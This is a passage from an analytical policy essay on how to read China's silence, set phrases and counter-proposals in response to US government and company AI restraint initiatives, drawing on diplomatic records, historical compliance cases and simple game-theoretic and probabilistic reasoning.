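# Interpreting Chinese non-response to US AI restraint initiatives

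## American restraint initiatives and the kinds of Chinese answer

Since 2022, American officials and companies have proposed or adopted limits on artificial intelligence (AI), including a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and one company's decision to postpone training its next model. China has joined some of these efforts. When it has not matched one, it has replied in general terms, made a proposal of its own, or not responded.

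Observers disagree about why China stays silent. Some conclude that Chinese officials do not mean what they say about AI safety and hope to gain ground while Americans slow down. Others suspect ordinary delay in a large bureaucracy, irritation over an unrelated quarrel, or an honest judgment that the danger is smaller than Americans think. The explanation matters for policy because an American government that expects no Chinese restraint has less reason to offer its own. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, since the silence is consistent with nearly all of them.

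### What counts as a restraint initiative

A restraint initiative is a proposal, pledge or unilateral step by the US government or a US company to limit the development or use of AI in a way that China could match. Export controls on advanced chips do not qualify, because they limit what China can buy without restricting American developers. An agreement to hold talks does not qualify either, because it sets no limits itself, though the talks may later produce one.

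The kind of answer China can give depends on who makes the initiative. A Chinese diplomat can co-sponsor a resolution that Washington sponsors at the United Nations, but an essay by the head of a company gives Chinese ministries no text to sign, and the company may not have its own government's support. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, wanted both countries to pace AI, meaning to deliberately slow the most capable systems so that safeguards could keep up. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) described both presidents as seemingly uninterested. Donald Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China did not match the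 companies' proposal, but the White House had not done so at that point either.

How to interpret China's silence also depends on whom an initiative addressed. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for coordination across the industry so that developers could slow or pause work if the risks grew (Hong Kong Herald, *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*). The following month more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*). Beijing could have replied to either appeal, but nobody had asked it a direct question, as a diplomatic note would. Some proposals concern China but are addressed to others. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated his September plan, which includes a step asking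 the US government to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

A third difference is whether the step depends on anyone else. Americans take a unilateral step whatever China does, so China chooses between a world in which only Americans hold back and one in which both sides do. A conditional offer lapses if China declines, so the choice is between both holding back and neither. A government that would like mutual restraint, but would like a one-sided advantage even more, would leave the unilateral step unmatched and accept the conditional offer. Declining a conditional offer therefore reveals more about what a government wants than ignoring a unilateral step does, if the offer is credible. A government that doubts the Americans will keep their half of the bargain faces a different choice.

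Finally, some initiatives are costlier signals than others. A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what the act conveys. An act that only a sincere proposer would be willing to take helps a listener tell it apart from an insincere one, while a speech that both would make does not. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending something at the outset that it cannot recover, or it can tie its hands, for instance with a public commitment that voters or allies would punish it for breaking. The same logic applies to companies.

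In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long initial phase of training, by at least six weeks, as the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a frontier model to improve its successors, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day period. The delay is a much stronger signal of restraint than the proposed law, because Anthropic cannot recover the lost time, while the law would bind competitors as well and may never pass.

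Beijing, though, may see even the delay as a small sacrifice. Such a signal works only if its audience can see the sacrifice and believes it was real. The evidence for the delay is Anthropic's own announcement, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος noted that the company's shares rose 5% that day. One day's move after a volatile first week of trading is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company, but it would hardly persuade a sceptic that the company had made a sacrifice.

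### Kinds of answer

Reciprocation means answering the other side's step with a comparable one. Anything less is non-response, which covers five kinds of behaviour with rather different implications.

Silence is the absence of any public reply from someone who can speak for the government. It is hard to establish because governments also answer in private, and a spokesperson often says nothing until a reporter asks. Observers can also mistake unofficial remarks for an official answer. In December 2026, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relayed remarks from a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said there that "development is paramount". Gao and the other speakers were senior experts with some access to policymakers, but despite the headline, they were not announcing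 government policy.

Delay means that China postpones a decision, or accepts something in principle but does not carry it out. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 may be an example. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined plans for the channel in mid-November without saying whether it was operating. Its status was still unclear in early December, according to Free Press Journal. Neither account establishes which government was holding it up, so it would be premature to count this as a Chinese delay.

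A set phrase is a stock formula that officials use without accepting or declining a proposal. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported that two days after Amodei's September essay, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" and warned against fear-mongering. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, used almost the same adjectives in October. In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form closed blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Repetition identifies a phrase as set. Officials could have given the same answer to many other questions, so an analyst should be slow to treat it as a considered verdict on the proposal.

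Sometimes it is unclear what such a phrase is meant to answer. Xinhua presented Guo's remarks as a response to calls for slowing AI down, while ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry as rebuffing a call for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities. The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China judged the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reported that he began his reply by noting the remarks of American industry figures.

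Set phrases can also be friendly. In September, Trump claimed that Xi Jinping liked his term "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The ministry said it respected the American wording but, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

A refusal is an explicit no. Official refusals are less common in this record than the commentary suggests, and Guo's warning about fear-mongering comes about as close to one as any public statement. A counter-proposal changes the subject or the forum. Wang made one in October when he called for the two countries to guard against risks and also to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", as Global Times reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A counter-proposal can be a way to drop the original idea or to start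 negotiations, and the test is whether its author follows up with a text or a date.

Two further outcomes are often mistaken for non-response. One is parallel action at home, where China adopts a similar limit for its own developers without presenting it as an answer to anyone. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this is possible. It compares 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages, and deliberately excludes international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own audience. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, a Chinese safety standard requires disclosure of certain information about models, much as American guidance recommends transparency to users.

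That finding is limited because the researchers coded the documents by judgment and discussion, without formally measuring how often coders agreed. President Biden's successor has also since rescinded one of the main American documents, Biden's 2023 executive order. More importantly, Chinese rules that resemble American ones are not necessarily replies to them. China issued some of its rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, before any of the American initiatives considered here. Although parallel action is good evidence that a government takes a risk seriously, it is weak evidence of reciprocation.

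Analysts also tend to miscount cases in which China accepts a commitment later and in another format. China did not match the American nuclear pledge of 2022 when Washington made it, but it affirmed human control over nuclear use at a leaders' meeting in November 2024. An analyst who made a final assessment in 2023 would have recorded the American initiative as a failure.

### The record from 2022 to December 2026

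China has been less uniformly unresponsive to American proposals than lists of the unanswered ones suggest, since those lists tend to begin with the refusals. The clearest example is the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored. The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024, without a vote according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). Fortune (2024) and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) both reported that China was among the 123 co-sponsors. The resolution includes a limit on AI use, calling on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, a clause that Silicon Republic quoted at the time.

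China's co-sponsorship proves little about its intentions, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations and a government that planned to change nothing could still have sponsored this one. Bloomberg (2024) reported that China joined "at the last minute" of an American effort that had lasted months. The delay could reflect slow clearance in Beijing, bargaining over the wording, or reluctance to be left out of a popular text. The co-sponsorship does rule out the claim that China rejects AI initiatives simply because they are American.

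China followed with its own resolution, on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, which the UN General Assembly adopted with American support on 1 July 2024. This was the closest the two countries came to an exchange in the period. The text, which Digital Watch reproduces as *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, reaffirms the American-led resolution by number. China moved the subject towards development, its usual emphasis, but left the earlier resolution in place.

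The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a point of comparison, although it was a British initiative. Both China and the United States signed it, and it acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause harm, even catastrophic harm. At the follow-up summit in Seoul six months later, China did not join the intergovernmental statement, while Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the pledges for companies. Siddiqui and colleagues took this as a sign that the consensus had limits and that private engagement continued. But at the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States did not.

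| Date | Proposer | Request | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US government | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No matching pledge at first; acceptance in another format in November 2024 |
| February 2023 | US government | Endorse a political declaration on responsible military use of AI | No endorsement |
| November 2023 | British government (comparison) | Acknowledge shared AI risks in the Bletchley Declaration | Signed |
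| March 2024 | US government, at the UN | Refrain from using AI systems incompatible with human rights law | Joined as co-sponsor; own resolution followed in July |
| May 2024 | South Korean and British governments (comparison) | Join the intergovernmental statement at Seoul | Government did not join; Zhipu AI signed the company pledges |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | Pace the most capable AI systems | Set phrase from the foreign ministry on 14 September, with a further answer the next day |
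| Late September 2026 | Both governments | Hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents | Accepted; status of both unclear in early December |
| November 2026 | US government | Agree on "joint guardrails" and on human involvement in major military decisions | Accepted by the American account; the Chinese account is more general |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Limit by law how fast AI may improve its successors; Anthropic delays its own next model | Chinese experts rejected a slowdown, which is not a government answer |

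Whether the November 2026 entry records a Chinese commitment on military AI or only a principle depends on whose account one uses. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. The Chinese government's published summary of the meeting, as quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, has the same general wording as Xinhua's report. Trump then announced the "joint guardrails" in Washington without any details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

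A table like this almost certainly undercounts silence, because signatures and press briefings are recorded, while a proposal that drew no reaction in Beijing tends to drop out of the news. The table omits the calls of June and July 2026, which addressed the industry or the world at large and would be wrong to count as Chinese failures to reply. It has too few entries for a count of yeses and noes to show much. Still, the texts that China joined in 2023 and 2024 were broad and demanded little, which is about what one would expect from either a cautious government or an insincere one.

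### Five explanations

The first explanation is bad faith, meaning that China professes a concern or commitment it does not hold, or intends to exploit American restraint. The second is slow decisions, meaning that the Chinese system has not yet settled on an answer because many offices must agree and only the top leaders can commit the country. The third is face or protest, where officials withhold an answer to avoid seeming pressed or lectured, or to show anger about another dispute such as chip controls or Taiwan. The fourth is doubt about motives, the suspicion that an American limit is meant to keep China behind. The fifth is a different reading of the risk, where Chinese decision-makers have considered the danger and think it smaller, more distant or better handled by other means.

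Several of these explanations can be true at once, because Chinese officials may give the same answer for different reasons. A diplomat may resent being told what to do by a foreign company, an adviser may think the danger is exaggerated, and a planner may be happy for Anthropic to lose six weeks. The explanations can also reinforce one another, as when distrust of the proposer makes officials slower to study the proposal. So evidence that Beijing decides slowly is not by itself evidence that it is sincere, and a proven case of opportunism would not show that it feigned its doubts about American motives.

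## The argument from no answer to bad faith

People who are suspicious of China's silence usually argue that a government that took the dangers of AI seriously would respond to restraint with restraint of its own. Since China has not done so, they conclude that its stated concerns are insincere. This conclusion follows if every government that took the dangers seriously would respond that way, and if China has in fact expressed the concern at issue, but neither assumption is safe.

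### The premises

The premise that a serious government would reciprocate does not always hold, because a government can take a danger seriously and still decline a particular remedy. It may think the proposed limit would not work, expect the other side to cheat, or prefer that someone else bear the burden. The White House had not matched Anthropic's September 2026 proposal for pacing either, so an analyst who applied the premise to both governments would have to call Washington insincere too.

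Some critics of Washington would accept that, but the same premise leads to less plausible conclusions about other countries. At a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2018, almost every state that spoke stressed the need for human control, but the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia rejected any move to negotiate new law. Wareham (2018) recorded both facts in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty. Few people would infer that Britain and France didn't care about human control of weapons. They may have thought a treaty was premature.

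American officials have drawn the same inference about China and nuclear arms control. Elbridge Colby, who worked on defence strategy early in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" like those Washington and Moscow had developed to reduce nuclear risk. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, argued instead that Chinese leaders have historically valued broad declarations of intent, such as their promise never to use nuclear weapons first, while American leaders have preferred numerical limits with detailed verification. A Chinese government could therefore decline an American-style agreement while wanting one of its own kind. Part of her case, that China had not yet begun a major nuclear build-up, is out of date because the Chinese arsenal has since grown quickly. This does not undermine her main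 point that rejecting one format for an agreement is weak evidence that a government does not want the goal.

Governments that take a risk seriously probably reciprocate more often than governments that do not. With this weaker premise, the argument no longer proves its conclusion, and its strength depends on how much more often they reciprocate.

The claim that China did not reciprocate can also go out of date, as it did when China accepted human control of nuclear weapons.

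Finally, the argument assumes that China has professed the concern that the initiative addresses, though its proponents rarely say so. At Bletchley China acknowledged that AI could cause even catastrophic harm, and Chinese officials often call for human control. They have not said that developers should slow down the most capable systems, and the foreign ministry's warning about fear-mongering suggested the opposite view. So declining to slow down is consistent with what China has said about pacing. Honest people often disagree about whether a catastrophic risk calls for slowing down, even if one can argue that anyone who really believed in the risk would want to.

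### Pretence, exploitation and open refusal

Commentators tend to confuse three kinds of behaviour that require different evidence: pretence, exploitation and open refusal. Pretence and exploitation are both forms of bad faith, but either can occur without the other. A ministry might feign concern purely for prestige, with no plan to overtake anyone. A government can also be sincerely worried and still plan to exploit the other side's restraint, just as a country that fears overfishing may send out more boats when its neighbour keeps its own in port. Open refusal need not involve bad faith, because a government that says no and gives its reasons has misled nobody, even if the reasons are selfish.

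To show pretence, an analyst needs private statements or conduct that contradict China's public statements. To show exploitation, the analyst needs evidence that China sped up because Americans slowed down, such as an order to bring forward a training run after Anthropic announced its delay. Evidence that Chinese developers carried on at the same speed would not be enough, since they were already trying to catch up before anyone proposed slowing down. A refusal doesn't show pretence or exploitation either, though it is bad news for anyone who hoped for an agreement.

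### Pledges and conduct

People who suspect bad faith have better evidence than silence. They point to occasions when China gave an answer and then appeared to act against it.

The best known is a remark Xi Jinping made beside President Obama in the White House Rose Garden on 25 September 2015. Xi was discussing construction in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea that China calls the Nansha Islands. He said that it did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi spoke through an interpreter, as the Public Papers of the Presidents (2015) note, but Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) gave the statement in nearly the same English words,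 so a mistranslation is unlikely. Reuters' *Xi denies China turning artificial islands into military bases* (2015) read the remark as denying any plan for military strongholds.

In the following years China built hangars and radar stations on its largest artificial islands there. CNBC reported in May 2018, citing US intelligence, that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of its outposts. In 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had fully militarised at least three islands.

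It is less clear that Xi was lying. He spoke of present intentions, did not define militarisation and signed nothing. A Chinese spokesperson had said openly in April 2015 that the islands would serve defence needs, among other purposes, and Chinese officials later argued that defensive installations on what they regard as their own territory are not militarisation. That argument sounds legalistic and evasive, since most listeners in 2015 would have understood Xi to be ruling out missile batteries, and he did not correct them. He may have meant to deceive them or may have changed his mind, but either way his statement was a poor guide to what China did later.

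The two presidents announced the US-China cyber agreement at the same press conference. Compliance with it is easier to check because outsiders were counting intrusions. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage for national security. Obama said he would now watch whether actions followed the words.

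*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, contains the fullest early count. It covers 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) cited the same research as showing more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. American intelligence officials quietly agreed that intrusions had declined, according to MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*.

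However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye had some interest in crediting public exposure, since its own business had published one of the best-known reports of Chinese hacking. The agreement therefore cannot explain much of the low numbers of 2016. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan.

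Even those intrusions are not clear breaches of the pledge. In several of them, FireEye did not see the hackers take any data. Some targets held technology with both military and commercial uses, so the hackers may have been doing ordinary espionage, which the agreement did not prohibit. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all the groups equally, because contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals operate alongside Chinese soldiers. However, FireEye would have missed hackers who had become better at avoiding detection. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that in June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, while a senior official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* was not yet ready to say that it was complying fully.

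By November 2018 American officials had changed their minds. Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity adviser at the National Security Agency, told a conference that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. According to Bloomberg's *China violating cyber agreement with U.S., NSA official says*, he said Chinese behaviour had worsened over the past year. But Reuters reported that he also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which had been investigating Chinese technology practices since August 2017, was harsher. According to FreightWaves' *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*, it found that Chinese cyber theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March 2018. Joyce's account deserves more weight because he conceded a point in China's favour, whereas USTR was arguing for one side of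 a trade war.

In *A New Old Threat*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai gave two possible explanations for the renewed hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It may already have been planning to move commercial spying from conspicuous military units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, and taken diplomatic credit for the lull in between. Alternatively, China may have kept the agreement while it benefited from doing so, and dropped it when American tariffs and investment restrictions left little to gain from compliance.

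China made the pledge in bad faith only if it planned from the start to keep hacking. Joyce dated the deterioration to 2017 and 2018, which fits a later lapse better. But if China had switched to quieter hackers, and American investigators needed a couple of years to learn to detect them, Washington might have seen much the same pattern. If American officials were right about 2018, then under either explanation the pledge did not hold China back once it became inconvenient.

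China's position on autonomous weapons bears more directly on AI restraint. On 13 April 2018, at the Geneva meeting, the Chinese delegation called for a new protocol to ban using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. When the campaigners questioned the delegation, it said it supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing or producing them, according to Wareham.

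The proposed ban was also narrower than it sounded. China's position paper that month listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons. They are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the target or conditions, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and banning it would leave China free to build a drone that chose its own targets, provided that it could distinguish soldiers from civilians or that someone could switch it off. Kania suggested that Beijing might be keeping its options open while putting pressure on democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. She also noted that a 2016 Chinese paper had supported a binding protocol, while the April 2018 paper, published a few days before the delegation's announcement, did not.

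There are reasons to doubt this was a trick. Kania herself thought the Chinese military was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders value central control and would hesitate to trust unpredictable machines. A ban on use alone is also an established form of arms control. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and the protocol on blinding lasers, which China cited as its model, bans use and transfer but not development.

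Above all, China was open about the limits of its position. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed to prohibit systems with all five characteristics and to let each country decide how to regulate the rest. It also called for "self-restraint" in research and development, a small step beyond China's 2018 position, but proposed no way to verify it. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) describes significant Chinese investments in robotics and swarming, work that the delegation had never offered to give up.

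Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) surveyed official, military and academic writing in China for *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. They found that ambiguity serves to balance international cooperation with national security, but also that Chinese authors actively debate the ethics. China (2025) called its own approach to military AI responsible and constructive, as almost any government would. The 2018 position was self-serving, and Beijing may have wanted to embarrass Washington with it, but it is a poor example of deceit.

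In all three cases, analysts can compare what China affirmed with what it did, but when China does not respond, they have no affirmation to compare. The cases help show how far to trust a Chinese promise once Beijing has made one, and they are a good reason to want verification. They may also justify a somewhat higher general expectation of bad faith, but critics remember them because they went badly, and a list of broken promises means little without a count of the promises China kept. Kania mentioned research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control commitments that constrained it.

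If anything, the cyber agreement suggests that an insincere government would agree. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was about to impose sanctions, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate. The resulting pledge saved Xi's state visit. Outsiders would struggle to verify whether China had slowed its AI development, so a leadership that wanted to lull Americans could likewise endorse a vague promise to slow down and then carry on, but it gives up that opportunity by staying silent.

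### How much a silence weighs

A simplified calculation, with illustrative numbers that nobody has measured, gives an idea of how far silence should shift an undecided analyst's view. Suppose the analyst initially gives bad faith a 50% chance, and that China would stay silent with probability 0.9 if it were acting in bad faith and 0.7 if it were not. The second number is high because slow decisions, wounded pride, distrust and honest disagreement also tend to produce silence.

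Suppose China is acting in bad faith in 100 of 200 equally likely worlds, and is silent in 90 of those and in 70 of the others. An analyst who observes silence is in one of 160 worlds, 90 of which are bad-faith worlds, so the silence raises the probability of bad faith from 50% to 56%.

The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the silence carried no information, so with a ratio this close to 1, an analyst's conclusion depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. Someone who began at 20% would end at 24%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 84%, so they would disagree about China about as much as they did before the silence.

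A broken promise could be much more informative than no answer. If China would break a specific commitment with probability 0.6 under bad faith and 0.1 otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and a single breach would raise the undecided analyst's probability of bad faith from 50% to 86%.

Repeated silences can be stronger evidence of bad faith than a single one, if they are independent. The probability of five in a row is 0.9^5, or 0.59, if China is acting in bad faith, and 0.17 if it is not. That puts the probability of bad faith at 78%, which is why a long list of unanswered proposals looks damning.

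But the silences may share a cause, such as a standing instruction to the foreign ministry not to engage with proposals from foreign companies, or a dispute that has halted talks on every channel. In that case, after the first silence the other four would follow whether or not China was acting in bad faith, and the probability of bad faith would stay near 56%. The real silences are probably only partly independent, since Anthropic made both the September and the November proposals of 2026 and the same ministry would speak for China on each. If the five silences provided as much evidence as two independent ones, the probability would be 62%.

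The most questionable number is the 0.9 probability of silence under bad faith. If an insincere government would rather collect credit for an empty promise, as Beijing may have done in 2015, that probability is lower. At 0.6, one silence would reduce the probability of bad faith from 50% to 46%. Anyone who sees bad faith in both the cyber agreement and the silence therefore needs to explain why China would make a false promise in one case and no promise in the other. One possible explanation is that the threat of sanctions made a promise valuable in 2015, whereas nobody has attached a comparable threat to pacing.

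An analyst who counts silence as evidence of bad faith must also count a reply as evidence against it. On the original numbers, China would reply with probability 0.1 under bad faith and 0.3 otherwise, so a reply should lower the probability of bad faith from 50% to 25%. An analyst who would dismiss the reply as a trick therefore cannot treat silence as evidence of bad faith.

### How officials read an adversary

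The political scientist Ole Holsti studied John Foster Dulles, who came close to reasoning in that way as President Eisenhower's Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. For *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Holsti collected Dulles's public statements from those years, including press conferences, speeches and testimony to Congress, and coded several thousand assertions about the Soviet Union. He scored them on how hostile and how successful Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong he thought the country was, and how good or bad he thought it was overall. Then he checked which of these judgments moved together over time.

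Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became less hostile, but his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly improved. He tended instead to see the Soviets as weaker or less successful. In 1956, for example, Moscow announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and warned that the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons. Holsti called this an inherent bad faith model. Dulles took even conciliatory behavior as proof that Moscow was hostile but weak, so it is hard to think of anything the Soviet government could have done to change his mind.

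Holsti's study covers only Dulles, whose public statements may reflect what he wanted Congress or the allies to hear. It also does not show that Dulles was wrong about Soviet motives, since an adversary may well make concessions out of weakness. Holsti objected to a belief that no evidence could correct, and the charitable reading of China is open to the same objection. An analyst who attributes every silence to slow paperwork and every broken pledge to American provocation has an inherent good faith model, and will learn as little from new evidence as Dulles did.

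Dulles was an extreme case, but more open-minded officials also judge intentions by unreliable methods. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archival records to compare how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the United States facing the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency, and the United States facing the Soviet Union again in Reagan's later years. Leaders relied heavily on vivid events and their own impressions of the people they met, and they interpreted new evidence in light of their existing beliefs. Intelligence services relied mainly on the adversary's military capabilities. Neither consistently gave costly signals the weight that theories of signalling predict.

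Leaders' personal impressions have a mixed record. Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word, while Reagan's growing trust in Mikhail Gorbachev proved largely justified. Yarhi-Milo's three periods are too few to show which method works better, and all of them concern European powers in the last century. Her findings do suggest that a president and his intelligence agencies might interpret the same Chinese silence differently, because each would rely mostly on other evidence, the president on how his last meeting with Xi went and the agencies on China's computing power.

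### Two ways of being wrong

Mistaking reluctance for hostility can do increasing harm, because each side reacts to the other's reaction. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

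Two tit-for-tat players cooperate indefinitely if neither makes a mistake. Suppose the American player misreads one cooperative Chinese move as a defection. In the next round the American player defects, while the Chinese player, who has seen only cooperation, cooperates. The round after, the Chinese player copies the defection and the American player copies the cooperation. They keep alternating in this way, each believing it is only responding to the other, and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second misreading may restore cooperation, or it may lock both into defection at 1 point each per round. If such mistakes are rare but keep happening, the long-run average is 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose each move by coin toss.

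Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod looked for remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), using computer tournaments in which players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Generous tit-for-tat, which lets some defections go unpunished, did very well when the other players had not adapted to such accidents. Contrite tit-for-tat, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without hitting back, did even better when they had adapted.

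Contrition only works if the player at fault knows it is at fault. When the American player misreads a Chinese move, neither side thinks it has anything to apologise for, so generosity is more useful. If both players overlooked one defection in ten at random, the chain of retaliation would end after nine defections on average.

Generosity loses points when the other player really is an exploiter. Someone who always cooperates with a player who always defects gets nothing, while the exploiter gets 5 points every round. A tit-for-tat player loses only the first round and then gets 1 point a round, the same as the exploiter. If the tit-for-tat player overlooks one defection in ten, its average falls to 0.9 and the exploiter's rises to 1.4. Over a long series of small rounds, that loss seems worth accepting to avoid getting stuck in a feud with a sincere partner.

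AI development may not be a long series of small rounds. If a lead of a few months turned out to be permanent, losing one round could matter more than everything afterwards, and the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. This is a strong argument against an open-ended, unverified American halt, but a much weaker one against a six-week delay, which a company can decline to repeat.

How to act on a suspicion of bad faith therefore depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose, again for illustration, that an American official must either trust China or not. If the chance of bad faith is 56%, distrust is the better choice when being exploited would do more than about 0.8 times as much harm as turning away a sincere partner. If the chance is 20%, exploitation would have to do more than four times as much harm. An official who fears losing the lead for good could reasonably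 refuse to go first while thinking that China is probably sincere. The official could justify the refusal by the size of the possible loss, without claiming that China's silence had revealed its intentions.

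## Slow and divided decision-making

China may leave an American proposal unanswered because Beijing has not yet decided how to respond. A limit on AI would affect diplomacy, industrial policy, censorship, military planning and intelligence, which are handled by different parts of the Communist Party and the state. If this is why China is silent, Americans mainly need patience. But slow decision-making could explain almost any silence, so the explanation is useful only if it leads to testable predictions.

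### Who has to agree

Only Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the head of the Party, can commit China to a limit on AI. Xi also chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, the Party body that settles major foreign policy questions, and Wang Yi runs its office. The foreign ministry drafts positions, conducts talks and answers reporters, but it has no power over the other ministries whose consent it needs.

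An AI proposal could involve many Chinese agencies. The Cyberspace Administration registers chatbots before companies release them to the public and polices what they say. The industry ministry oversees the companies that build models and chips, the science ministry oversees research, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, oversees investment in data centres. The Ministry of State Security would want to know what an agreement might reveal about Chinese systems. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, rather than to the cabinet. A proposal to slow down the most capable models would concern nearly all of these bodies.

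*Policy Making in China* (1988), by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the classic account of how such a system reaches decisions. They interviewed officials and studied energy decisions, including contracts with foreign oil companies and the proposed Three Gorges dam. They found that authority was fragmented below the top few leaders. Many ministries and provinces held the same rank, and a body could not give binding orders to another of equal rank. An official with a project therefore had to win over the other agencies one by one, or take the dispute to a leader who outranked them all. Leaders had little time and preferred proposals the agencies already agreed on. Policy moved slowly and in small steps, and agencies that could not decide a question could still delay it. Chinese governments had discussed the dam for decades before the legislature approved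 it in 1992.

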